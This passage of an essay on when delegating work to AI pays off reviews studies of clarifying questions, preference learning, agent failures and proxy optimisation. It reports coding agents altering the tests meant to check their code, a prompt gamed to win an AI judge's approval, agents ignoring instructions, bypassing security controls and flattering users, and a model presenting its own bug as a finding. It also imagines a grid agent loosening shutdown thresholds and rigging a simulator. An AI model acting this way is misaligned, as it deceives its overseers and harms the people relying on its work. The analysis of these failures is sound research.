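| Shortened report only | 22.4% | 0 |
| With answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| With answers to a specially trained model's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report | 41.6% | 0 |

On 250 faults, the difference between 35.6% and 36.8% is only three fixes. Asking fewer questions matters more. If each question takes two minutes to answer, answering GPT-5's questions takes about ten minutes and raises the chance of success by 13.2 points. Under the cost rule, this is worthwhile only if doing the task would take longer than about 77 minutes. For the trained model, the break-even is about 42 minutes.

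Only about 37% of either model's questions asked for something missing from the short report but present in the full one. A user can share an error message but probably can't explain the order in which a program's internal parts run. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a version without rewarding answerable questions, the success rate dropped to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. The full report is only a stand-in for the user's knowledge, though, and a real user might know things they never wrote down.

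Larger projects leave more to find out. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. An agent could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, then had to build the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without contacting the client, 49% after talking to the client, and 75% with the complete requirements. Asking closed about 62% of the gap between no contact and complete requirements. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after talking to the client.

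Agents didn't always understand the answers they received. Li and colleagues also quizzed them about 512 requirements, in a separate run so that the quiz couldn't influence the software. Depending on the model, agents answered incorrectly on 2.8–6.4% of the requirements that the client had revealed in full. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its software met it 86–91% of the time, compared with 34–68% when the explanation was wrong. Having an agent explain the important requirements before it starts could therefore be a useful check, and reading a paragraph takes much less time than reviewing a program.

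The simulated client was better informed than most real ones. It had the complete requirements from the start, and another model reviewed each reply for accuracy. The researchers also left out design work that is hard to judge objectively. So their results show how well agents can extract a criterion that someone can already state, but provide little evidence about tacit criteria.

An agent may also discover a gap only after it has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) contains coding and database tasks in which some of the missing or contradictory information emerges during the work. Agents rarely asked for help at the right time. One mid-sized model improved after training with a reward that favoured questions about real gaps and penalised needless ones. Poor timing is therefore partly a matter of training, but better timing doesn't help if nobody is available to answer.

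### Learning from choices

People who can't answer a question about their taste can often say which of two drafts they prefer. A common way to turn such choices into a metric is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each draft a score r and assumes that the chance of someone choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. If the director prefers a plain opening to a gushing one in nine comparisons out of ten, the best-fitting lead is ln 9, or about 2.2 points. For drafts that nobody has compared yet, developers train a *reward model*, usually a neural network that computes r from the text. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising

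Σ ln P(chosen over rejected)

Another program can use the resulting scoring function to select drafts or train a model, but a program that searches hard enough for high scores may exploit the function's mistakes.

Only differences between scores matter in the formula, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons can therefore establish that one draft is better than another, but not that either is acceptable. The director may prefer A to B and still refuse to send A. To set a quality threshold, she also has to mark some drafts as good enough.

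A single score can also average out preferences that depend on context. Suppose she always prefers jargon in applications to hospitals and always rejects it elsewhere. If half her comparisons concern hospitals and the data doesn't show which ones, the model will infer that she is indifferent to jargon. It will be wrong about her preference in every application, even though her choices were consistent.

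Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, and the time it takes depends on what she has to read. Finding the favourite among 16 paragraphs takes 15 comparisons, perhaps a quarter of an hour. Ranking all 16 can take 45 or more. For larger pieces of work, the comparisons soon take longer than the task. GDPval's experts needed 109 minutes per review, so 30 comparisons at that rate would take about 54 hours, enough time for a professional to do eight of the tasks. Learning a criterion this way makes sense for one person when the outputs are short and recur often, but for long reports it makes sense mainly when many people share the criterion and the work of comparing.

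### Paying to see the reward

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, usually treats the rewards as free. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018), Schulze and Evans point out that the human labour of constructing them is a significant cost. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that receive a reward for every action but have to pay a fee c to see it. In the simplest version, an agent chooses repeatedly among several options and tries to minimise

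Σ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent accepts a penalty to look and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an AI writes a weekly newsletter item in one of two styles, and the one the director prefers saves her ten minutes. The AI has a 60% chance of guessing which one she prefers. If she spent 20 minutes on a review to decide, the expected saving would rise from 6 minutes a week to 10, so the review would save time overall if more than five items remain.

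Krueger and colleagues show that the best strategy is to look for a while and then stop for good. If the agent doesn't look, it knows no more in the next round and has fewer rounds left to use what it could learn, so looking can only become less valuable. The argument assumes that the options' average rewards never change. With criteria drift, an agent that has stopped looking would keep serving a preference the person has given up.

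It also isn't enough to value one look at a time. A single rating rarely overturns the current favourite, so each may appear worthless even if five together would change the choice. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their own one-question-ahead estimate myopic. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate the number of looks, m, that it would take to change the agent's mind. The agent pays if

c × m < α × L

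where L is the expected loss from committing to the current favourite for all remaining rounds, and α adjusts how readily the agent pays. If changing its mind would take four ratings of five minutes each, and committing now would lose an hour over the year, the agent should continue to ask when α is 1. In simulations this rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it was more robust when the fee changed.

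Some differences between options aren't worth paying to learn. When feedback is free, an agent loses little while telling two nearly equal options apart, because the worse one is almost as good. When feedback carries a fee, the agent pays it in full for every look, however small the difference. Over n rounds, the worst-case loss then grows in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds. Nor should the agent pay for ratings of something every option includes. If every application has to contain the same legal notice, the director's opinion of it can't affect the choice.

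### Context that accumulates

Answers and ratings are more valuable if the AI retains them. With a memory feature, a project file or a list of past corrections, the AI can apply one statement to later tasks, which raises N in the cost rule. The director can record once that her charity writes "members" and never "clients".

In their cooking experiments, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave their assistant profiles of earlier users, which raised the share of those users' preferences it satisfied from 51.5% to 58.8%. For new users, whose profiles it didn't have, the share rose from 49.5% to 56.0%. Both groups gained about seven points, so most of the benefit seems to have come from what people have in common rather than from information about the individual. A memory attached to one person's account might help more, because the assistant wouldn't have to work out whom it was serving, as it did in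 these experiments.

But a stored preference can be right in general and wrong for the task at hand. If the director applies to a hospital whose form uses "clients" throughout, her rule about "members" could make the answers confusing. Suppose the rule saves three minutes when it fits the task, and fixing the answers takes 20 minutes when it doesn't. Over ten tasks, it saves 27 minutes and loses 20 if it is wrong once, but saves 24 and loses 40 if it is wrong twice. She could add an exception for hospitals, but then she has to foresee when her rule will fail.

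Memory can also make an AI less likely to ask. In the example of the annual summary, the AI asked because it saw only a 70% chance that the summary was for the trustees. If it remembers that the last six summaries were for trustees, it may raise that estimate to 98% and write without asking. This usually saves time. But if the director has just begun a round of fundraising and the true chance is still 70%, the AI estimates that asking would save an average of 36 seconds when it would actually save 9 minutes.

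The agent benchmarks AM-Bench and *SWE-Clar* start each task afresh, so they can't measure how often an agent would wrongly carry a preference from one task to another.

### What an AI can infer and what it has to be told

Shared conventions are the easiest part of a criterion for an AI to infer, so a person can often leave them out. Better models help, though the gain was modest in Yang and colleagues' test: the reasoning model o3-mini reliably met 44.7% of unstated requirements, compared with about 37% for Llama 3.3.

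Private requirements are different, because general knowledge doesn't reveal what a particular client wants from a booking system. An agent can learn many of them by asking, if the client knows the answer and the agent realises there is something to ask. Agents often don't realise this about local rules, which are also the requirements where a short statement can help most. A rule such as "Don't open the credentials folder" takes five seconds to type, and in AM-Bench, agents with complete instructions almost always kept to the constraints. Huang and colleagues therefore advise people with little time to state the constraints first, then the result they want, and then the information the agent will need.

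Changing requirements are the hardest to judge from these studies. Li and colleagues found that when clients in the original freelance conversations added requirements to their first request, an average of 69% of the additions came in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came later, perhaps because nobody had asked earlier or because the clients worked out what they wanted as the project took shape. The benchmark can't be used to tell which, because the simulated client has the final requirements from the start. If clients often work out what they want during the project, even an agent that asks every sensible question at the start will miss some of their requirements.

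## What studies of delegation to AI have measured

An engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, knew a lot about how their team's code worked that Claude wouldn't know by default. They could have tried to perfect a prompt explaining it all, but decided, "I'm just going to go and do it myself." The engineer called this the "cold start problem" and thought it was probably the biggest obstacle to using Claude.

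This is one person's account of S exceeding D. Researchers have measured most of the terms in the cost rule in some form, but often in words, dollars or ratings instead of minutes.

### What Anthropic's staff hand over

The remark comes from Anthropic's (2025) study of its own staff. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code. Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others to mean a quick check.

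Their reasons for delegating mostly match the terms of the cost rule. They delegated work that was easy to check, where C is small compared with D, and throwaway code, where L is small. One person didn't use Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes, which resembles the "complexity floor" that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

Engineers disagreed about whether to use Claude inside or outside their own expertise. Experts can check a result quickly, but they save less time because they can also do the task quickly. Beginners have more to gain but are more likely to miss a bad result. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", and only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

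Two of the findings don't fit the cost rule well. First, people preferred to delegate what bored them, and said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work, on average. Someone might reasonably choose 70 minutes of delegating over 60 minutes of tedium. Second, they estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise. For that work, D is the wrong comparison. Suppose a dashboard would take four hours to build by hand and would save the team one hour. If delegating it takes 90 minutes of someone's time, that is much less than four hours but still more than the dashboard saves.

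The study does not report how long staff spent explaining, checking or redoing tasks. Staff reported a 50% gain in productivity, but some said they spent significantly more time on tasks with Claude because they had to clean up its code or make sense of code they hadn't written. These results are all self-reported, the responses weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. The most capable models available to staff were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are now well out of date.

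The transcripts are more objective. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the tasks became somewhat more complex. People may have had less to explain or correct, but a turn can be one word or three pages, so the number of turns doesn't measure S.

### The same developers with and without AI

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial that timed developers' work. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster.

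A task that takes 100 minutes by hand would therefore take 119 minutes with AI. By their own estimate, the developers would have thought the same task takes nearly 150 minutes by hand. Anthropic cites this trial as a reason for caution about its own figures. It also suggests that its staff may be better at choosing what to delegate, since they tend to do themselves the kinds of task that METR associated with the slowdown, such as those needing a lot of tacit knowledge. But METR's developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks where it was permitted, so they could have made the same choice. If they couldn't tell that AI was slowing them down, they would have had trouble knowing which tasks to do themselves.

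METR also recorded the developers' screens. With AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of the time, or about 11 of the 119 minutes in the example. That is less than the 19 extra minutes, so this part of C and of the redoing doesn't explain the whole slowdown.

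The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers used tools from early 2025. METR started a second experiment later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR considered the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand, probably the ones where AI helped most.

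### Writing for an AI and for a colleague

Neither METR experiment provides a separate figure for S, since developers wrote prompts at many points during a task. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, looked only at the request. They asked 16 software engineers, researchers and designers at their own institution, all experienced with AI agents, to choose a project that would take a few months. Each participant described the same project twice, once for a new human colleague and once for an AI, with 20 minutes for each version.

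The versions for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175. Participants gave the colleague a goal and didn't specify how to reach it. For the AI, they listed the exact outputs they wanted, and many also named the sources it should use or said when it should stop and ask. One participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple.

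The study doesn't show that S is twice as large for an AI, because participants had the same 20 minutes for both versions and may have spent as long on the shorter one. They described condensing their rambling thoughts for a colleague, whose attention is limited, but were happy to give an AI everything they had. Careful editing can make a short document take as much effort as a long, unedited one.

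The colleague's version also leaves out work that other people did earlier. One participant, who was planning a home renovation, said he would expect a person he hired to know about the planning department already. But somebody has to find and interview that person, and a new colleague usually needs weeks to learn how a team works. This work counts toward S too, but it is spread over years of tasks. It can't be spread that way for an AI that starts each project with no memory of the last one.

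Nobody ran the requests, so we can't tell whether the additional 171 words would have raised p. Petridis and colleagues told participants to imagine the best models of the time, which included GPT-5 and Claude 3.7, but the participants relied on their past experience and may have included detail that only older models needed.

Writing the request may not be the most time-consuming part of a project like this. One participant wanted the AI to report at least once a day on what it had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do next and whether its thinking had changed. If a project lasts 60 working days and each daily report takes ten minutes to read and answer, the reports take ten hours, or 30 times as long as writing the request. Some of that time goes to checking the work and some to stating what the person wants, which participants admitted they often don't know when a project begins.

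### Supervision, and the errors people miss

Studies of failures cover more of what happens after the request. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, three centred on coding and five on AI agents more broadly. One user complained that an agent needed so much supervision that the work took several times longer than doing it alone. They used a language model to search the posts for cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, and found 6,623 cases in 4,367 posts.

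That is under 3% of the posts, but it isn't a failure rate, because many posts don't describe a particular task, people are more likely to write about failures than successes, and the search missed about a third of the failures in a sample the researchers checked by hand. The collection is more useful for showing what kinds of failure occur.

The most common complaint, in 15.4% of the cases, was that an agent kept running without making progress. In another 13.0% the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in 11.5% it departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. So in roughly a quarter of the cases, the user had probably already told the agent what they wanted. They had spent the effort S with little benefit, and a longer statement might not have helped. In 7.5% of the cases the agent did work outside the task, which a clearer statement of the limits might have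 prevented.

Complaints about ignored instructions, abandoned plans and similar failures fell from 31% to 21% of the total between January 2025 and June 2026. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models now follow instructions better and that people have responded by delegating larger tasks.

They also asked 73 experienced users to each recall a failure. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and the answers together covered 14 of the 23 types that the researchers had identified on Reddit. Each participant then read about five types, with an example of each, and said whether they had experienced them. Every type had happened to at least one participant. For instance, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A survey that asks people to recall failures without showing them examples will therefore miss many of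 them.

Participants also rated how serious each type of failure was and how easy it was to notice. The two ratings had a rank correlation of −0.61, so the types rated most serious, such as an agent bypassing a security control, tended to be rated hardest to notice. Multiplying an average q by an average L underestimates the qL term in the cost rule when the worst errors are also the hardest to notice.

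Suppose 5% of results contain a small error, which wastes ten minutes if nobody catches it, and another 5% contain a large one, which wastes ten hours. The person misses one in ten of the small errors and half of the large ones. The expected loss is about 15 minutes per task, nearly all of it from the large errors. Multiplying the overall error rate of 10% by the average miss rate of 30% and the average loss of 305 minutes would give only about nine minutes.

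These are opinions about failures, many of them hypothetical, not counts of missed errors. People who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than did people who had only read about it. But people can only report failures they eventually noticed, so we can't use their answers to estimate how many errors nobody noticed.

The seriousness ratings are also a poor guide to the effort of redoing work. One participant discarded all of an agent's changes and fixed the fault by hand, yet rated the failure as only slightly serious. That participant now writes explicit limits into every request and reads all the changes before accepting them, so the failure led to one repair plus a little more S and C on every later task. Changing the instructions was the most common long-term response, making up 36% of those participants described. Others checked more of the work by hand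 or restricted what the agent could do without asking.

### When an AI hands work to another AI

Delegation has some overhead even when one AI model delegates to another. In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) built a system in which an expensive model leads a task and hands supporting work, such as finding code, running tests or searching documents, to a small model on the user's own hardware. The expensive model writes a short brief for each piece of work, checks the report that comes back, sometimes redoes the work, and makes the main changes itself. Gu and Lin could measure the cost of these steps in dollars.

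They compared the two arrangements on three sets of coding tasks.

| Task set | Calls to the expensive model, working alone | Cost per task, alone | Cost per task, delegating | Relative cost | Relative cost if the small model also charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 32 | $0.24 | $0.11 | 44% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61 | $0.62 | $0.23 | 37% | 43% |
| DeepSWE | 176 | $2.11 | $0.70 | 33% | 38% |

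Delegation left the number of solved tasks unchanged on all three sets. It saved more on longer tasks. On tasks that took the expensive model more than 200 calls alone, delegation cut its cost to about a quarter and never raised it. On tasks that took fewer than 25 calls, the cost fell only to about 60%, and 11% of those tasks cost more with delegation.

A fixed cost of delegating would produce this pattern. Suppose that writing briefs and reading reports costs the equivalent of eight calls, and that the expensive model still does 22% of the work. A task of 250 calls would then fall to 25% of its original cost and a task of 20 calls to 62%, while a task of ten calls would become slightly more expensive. (I chose the eight and the 22% to fit the pattern, and calls don't all cost the same.) But some of the 11% may be due to chance. The same model can take a different number of steps on the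 same task from one run to the next, so a few short tasks would probably have cost more the second time even without delegation.

A general instruction mattered more than the choice of small model. It told the expensive model to delegate investigation and testing, make the code changes itself, ask for short reports, and verify any fact that a fix depended on. Without this instruction, a two-billion-parameter model lowered the team's score on DeepSWE from 29 to 22 solved tasks out of 50. With it, the team solved 30. The instruction had to be written only once for all the tasks, so S/N was close to zero.

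Gu and Lin also found that the small model's own ability hardly mattered. The two-billion-parameter model solved none of the 30 tasks they gave it to do alone. It was good enough as an assistant because the expensive model delegated narrow work to it that was quick to verify, and made the decisions about what the code should do itself.

None of this reduces what the user has to explain. The expensive model can write a good brief in 45 words because it is given the user's request, and any requirement missing from the request will also be missing from the brief. With delegation, the median DeepSWE task also took 38 minutes instead of 25, and short tasks took about twice as long. The longer wait adds to R for anyone who has nothing else to do in the meantime.

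### Too little ability or too little briefing?

When a result fails, the person needs to know whether the AI couldn't do the work or lacked information about what they wanted. A better explanation helps only in the second case. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own work, which comes close to addressing this question.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt, no human help, a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work.

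A report that has to satisfy 20 criteria and satisfies 13 has failed, and someone still has to find and fix the other seven problems, so 65% is the wrong value for p. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these results if a person had submitted them. By that standard p was zero. Repairing a result might still have been quicker than starting from nothing, but Hong and colleagues didn't time the repairs.

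Some failures look like a lack of ability. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the limit on their answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented this as a key finding about the models. No research organisation would want that, so Epoch hardly needed to tell the model not to do it. Other failures are more ambiguous. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple one. Perhaps the model couldn't design a clean chart, or perhaps the examples didn't convey what makes a chart right for Epoch and the designer had learned it from months of working there.

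The October design can't separate these explanations because it doesn't appear to have varied the briefing. Epoch could separate them by giving the same model the same task twice, once with the ordinary briefing and once with the full list of grading criteria. If the score rises a lot, the briefing was the problem. Epoch could also compare the model with a new employee given exactly the same context. Even then, a poor briefing would be hard to distinguish fully from a lack of ability, since one sentence such as "check whether any answers were cut off" would probably have prevented GPT-6 Astra's mistake. More instructions can make up for some lack of ability, but only if the person writing them can predict the mistake.

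In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees either. People at Epoch graded the work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are about equal on Epoch's general capabilities index. If both had the same briefing, the 17-point gap must come from the models, but it could still reflect how well they guess what Epoch wants. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that their standard differed from Epoch's even when they had a good example to compare with.

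Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Epoch evidently expects less of a contractor than of an employee, so the same work can pass or fail depending on whether it replaces a contractor's or an employee's.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies measured both how long people take to state a criterion and how long the same task takes to do. METR timed people doing tasks but did not separate the time they spent writing prompts from the rest. GDPval reports times for doing and checking the tasks, but not for writing the requests. Petridis and colleagues collected requests but fixed the time for writing them, and the projects would take months to do. The experiments in which researchers removed information from a request show how much that information raises the chance of success, but not how long a person would need to supply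 it.

A fair comparison would also have to account for the thinking required both to do a task and to delegate it. Researchers could ask one group to do a task and another to write a complete request before doing the same task. The difference between the groups' total times would be the time added by writing the request. Timing only the writing would overstate this difference because it would include thinking that the task requires anyway.

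Choosing the tasks would be just as difficult. Records of delegated work mostly contain tasks someone thought worth explaining. The engineer with the cold start problem did the work alone, so there is no transcript of the prompt they decided not to write. To find out how often S exceeds D, researchers would have to ask people to write requests for tasks they would rather do themselves. In METR's second experiment, people were already unwilling to do the reverse, which was to work without AI on tasks they would rather have delegated.

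## When an AI optimises an incomplete criterion

Suppose each line of a 10,000-line bill may be wrong by up to one cent. If a rounding fault makes every line a cent too high or too low at random, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically off by about a dollar. A seller who chooses the errors will make every line a cent too high, which adds $100 to the total without breaking the one-cent limit.

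Most errors in approximate programs are like the rounding fault. Skipping every second repetition of a loop is unrelated to the quality metric, so the resulting errors are not especially likely to be ones the metric misses. A search for high scores is more likely to produce such errors, because it keeps whatever scores well, including results that do so only because of a gap in the metric.

This difference appears in other fields. Fawzi (2016) notes in *Robustness of classifiers* that image classifiers can be fairly robust to random noise but vulnerable to changes chosen to do the most harm. The difference can also arise in approximate computing if there is an attacker. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) describes work by Yellu and colleagues on attacks that hide malicious changes among a program's ordinary errors. They call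 for new accuracy metrics that can tell harmless errors from malicious ones, which a limit on error size can't do.

### How selection makes a rare flaw common

Optimising an incomplete criterion can select flawed work even when nobody is trying to exploit the criterion. Suppose one draft in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it the highest possible score. Someone who takes a single draft has a 0.1% chance of getting a flawed one. If a program writes 100 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With 1,000 drafts, it is 63%.

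*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of pursuing a score: training a model's parameters, selecting among its outputs, and revising its instructions. Any of them can make a rare error common, even if the system doesn't understand the metric's defect. An imperfect metric is harmful when its errors favour bad results over good ones, among the results the AI can produce. A metric that gives every draft five points too many still ranks the best draft first, so more selection still helps.

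Recent systems do find such errors. Wahi reports that revising a prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, cite reports of coding agents that modified the tests meant to check their code. These cases show that gaming happens but don't establish how often.

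### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when a stated criterion omits something entirely. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. The AI gets a proxy that depends on only J of them (J < L). A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s are possible. Raising any attribute uses up some of the room the constraint leaves, so all the attributes compete for a shared resource. The AI raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

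Suppose the charity director asks an AI to raise as much money as possible by email and doesn't mention supporters' goodwill. Both depend on how the charity uses its supporters' attention, so money and goodwill can't add up to more than 10 points. The value to the charity is the sum of the two, except that points below zero count double. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Money | Goodwill | Value to the charity |
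|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| The AI uses the spare attention | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| It has used up all the goodwill | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Supporters are annoyed | 12 | −2 | 8 |
| Supporters are angry | 20 | −10 | 0 |
| Goodwill reaches its minimum | 30 | −20 | −10 |

The AI helps at first, then trades goodwill for money at no net gain, and then does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. While any goodwill remains, the AI can exchange some of it for money, so the process has not settled.

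The loss depends on how low that minimum is. If goodwill couldn't fall below zero, the director would end up with 10 points, more than she started with. Their main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit, which is that pushing any attribute far enough, up or down, must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. When this holds, fully optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy brings utility to or below any given level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

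Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. It has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being), and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best state has 5 points of each, for a total utility of 20. If the proxy is the sum of two attributes and the other two can fall to zero, the system ends with about 7.1 points of each attribute in the proxy, for a total utility of about 14.1. They found that utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever pair they put in the proxy.

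Three assumptions make the result this strong. First, the AI never stops optimising. Its first step in the table is a clear improvement, and a director who wants one email may never get near the bottom row. Second, everything competes for the same resource, whereas fixing the spelling in a report rarely makes it less accurate. Third, the AI gives no weight to what the proxy omits. This indifference is enough to produce the result, even though the AI doesn't prefer the wrong action, as the airport guard in Battigalli and Maggi's contract model did. But current language models follow many conventions that nobody states, so an ordinary short request is probably less dangerous than the theorem implies.

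Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to limit the AI's impact by keeping the omitted attributes unchanged. With goodwill fixed at 4, the AI can raise money from 4 to at most 6, and every gain on the proxy is a real gain. The difficulty is that nobody has written down the many things the AI has to leave alone.

The other remedy is to update the proxy as the situation changes. The person looks at the current state at regular intervals and asks for the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*:

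(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

This is the utility gained from attribute i per unit of the shared resource. When money is at 12 and goodwill at −2, a point of goodwill is worth twice as much as a point of money, so the director should tell the AI to restore goodwill. The method works only if the AI changes things slowly compared with how often she checks and doesn't waste resources. If it might destroy goodwill without raising any money, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

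In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. But each update takes the director's time, so under the cost rule she no longer spends S only once.

### When competence is the danger

In Marklund and colleagues' model, an agent that acts at random is useless but safe. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. If it acted at random, it would probably never get a change accepted. A very capable agent, told to reduce outages while passing simulation tests, could loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and modify the simulator so the tests still pass. Outages would become rarer until a catastrophic blackout occurred.

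They also ask how much a designer would have to state to prevent this. Under their assumptions, the number of bits of information about the designer's preferences must be at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/e) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − e))]

Here v is the lowest safe level of performance, and e is slightly above what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary goal. The remaining quantity, a, is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome the designer might name in advance.

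If v is 0.5 and e is 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, roughly the plain text of a short book. That is too much for a single request, but a company could manage it. Marklund and colleagues expect the real number to be prohibitively large, because describing a single outcome could take terabytes and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

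The estimate depends on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but knowing one group's value still reveals nothing about the other groups. Human preferences are far more regular than that. Someone who objects to a blackout in March also objects to one in April, so the designer doesn't have to list them separately.

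### What fills the gaps in a contract

People often give each other incomplete instructions, usually without disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, attribute this to the shared norms and, if necessary, courts that supply a contract's missing terms. For example, a contract might promise $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday without covering hurricanes or rotten peas.

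"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a robot that gets a reward for every box it carries across a room with a person whose contract pays for the same thing. When a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The person walks around it because they might otherwise have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed.

A general penalty for changing things isn't an adequate substitute. If the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think listing a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conclude that an AI instead needs to be able to predict which actions the community would condemn and count that condemnation against those actions.

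Language models have made progress on the first since 2018. A current model almost certainly knows that it shouldn't knock over a vase. But it may not know a rule that applies only in one office, and knowing a norm has little effect if training or selection rewards only the number of boxes. The threat of a lawsuit or a bad reputation also doesn't affect an AI the way it affects a contractor, so the person who delegated the work may bear the whole loss.

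In their survey of contract theory, they also point out that paying teachers according to test scores can lead them to spend less time on creative problem solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may be better. Stating the measurable part of a criterion more forcefully can therefore make the result worse. For example, a person who demands at least 20 citations in a report may get them along with a weaker argument.

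### Choosing among the better options

An AI can also put less effort into raising the score. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the AI safety institute MIRI, had already proposed a specific way to limit optimisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal.

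A *quantilizer* starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top share q, and picks from those at random. This can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

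Cost here means harm that the proxy doesn't count. Suppose a shop's staff place one ruinous order in every 10,000, at a cost of $1 million. That averages $100 per order. An AI takes over the ordering and chooses from the kinds of order the staff would place. (The gains in the table are invented.)

| Share of orders kept (q) | Average gain on the proxy | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed net gain |
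|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, the same as the staff | $2,000 | $100 | $1,900 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% | $9,000 | $10,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.1% | $11,000 | $100,000 | −$89,000 |

The guarantee weakens as the AI selects more strictly. Keeping the top 10% of orders is the best choice here, and at 1% the possible hidden cost already exceeds the gain. If the AI kept only one order in 10,000, that order could be the ruinous one every time. These worst cases occur only if ruinous orders score very well, which is the possibility the method is supposed to guard against when the proxy is incomplete.

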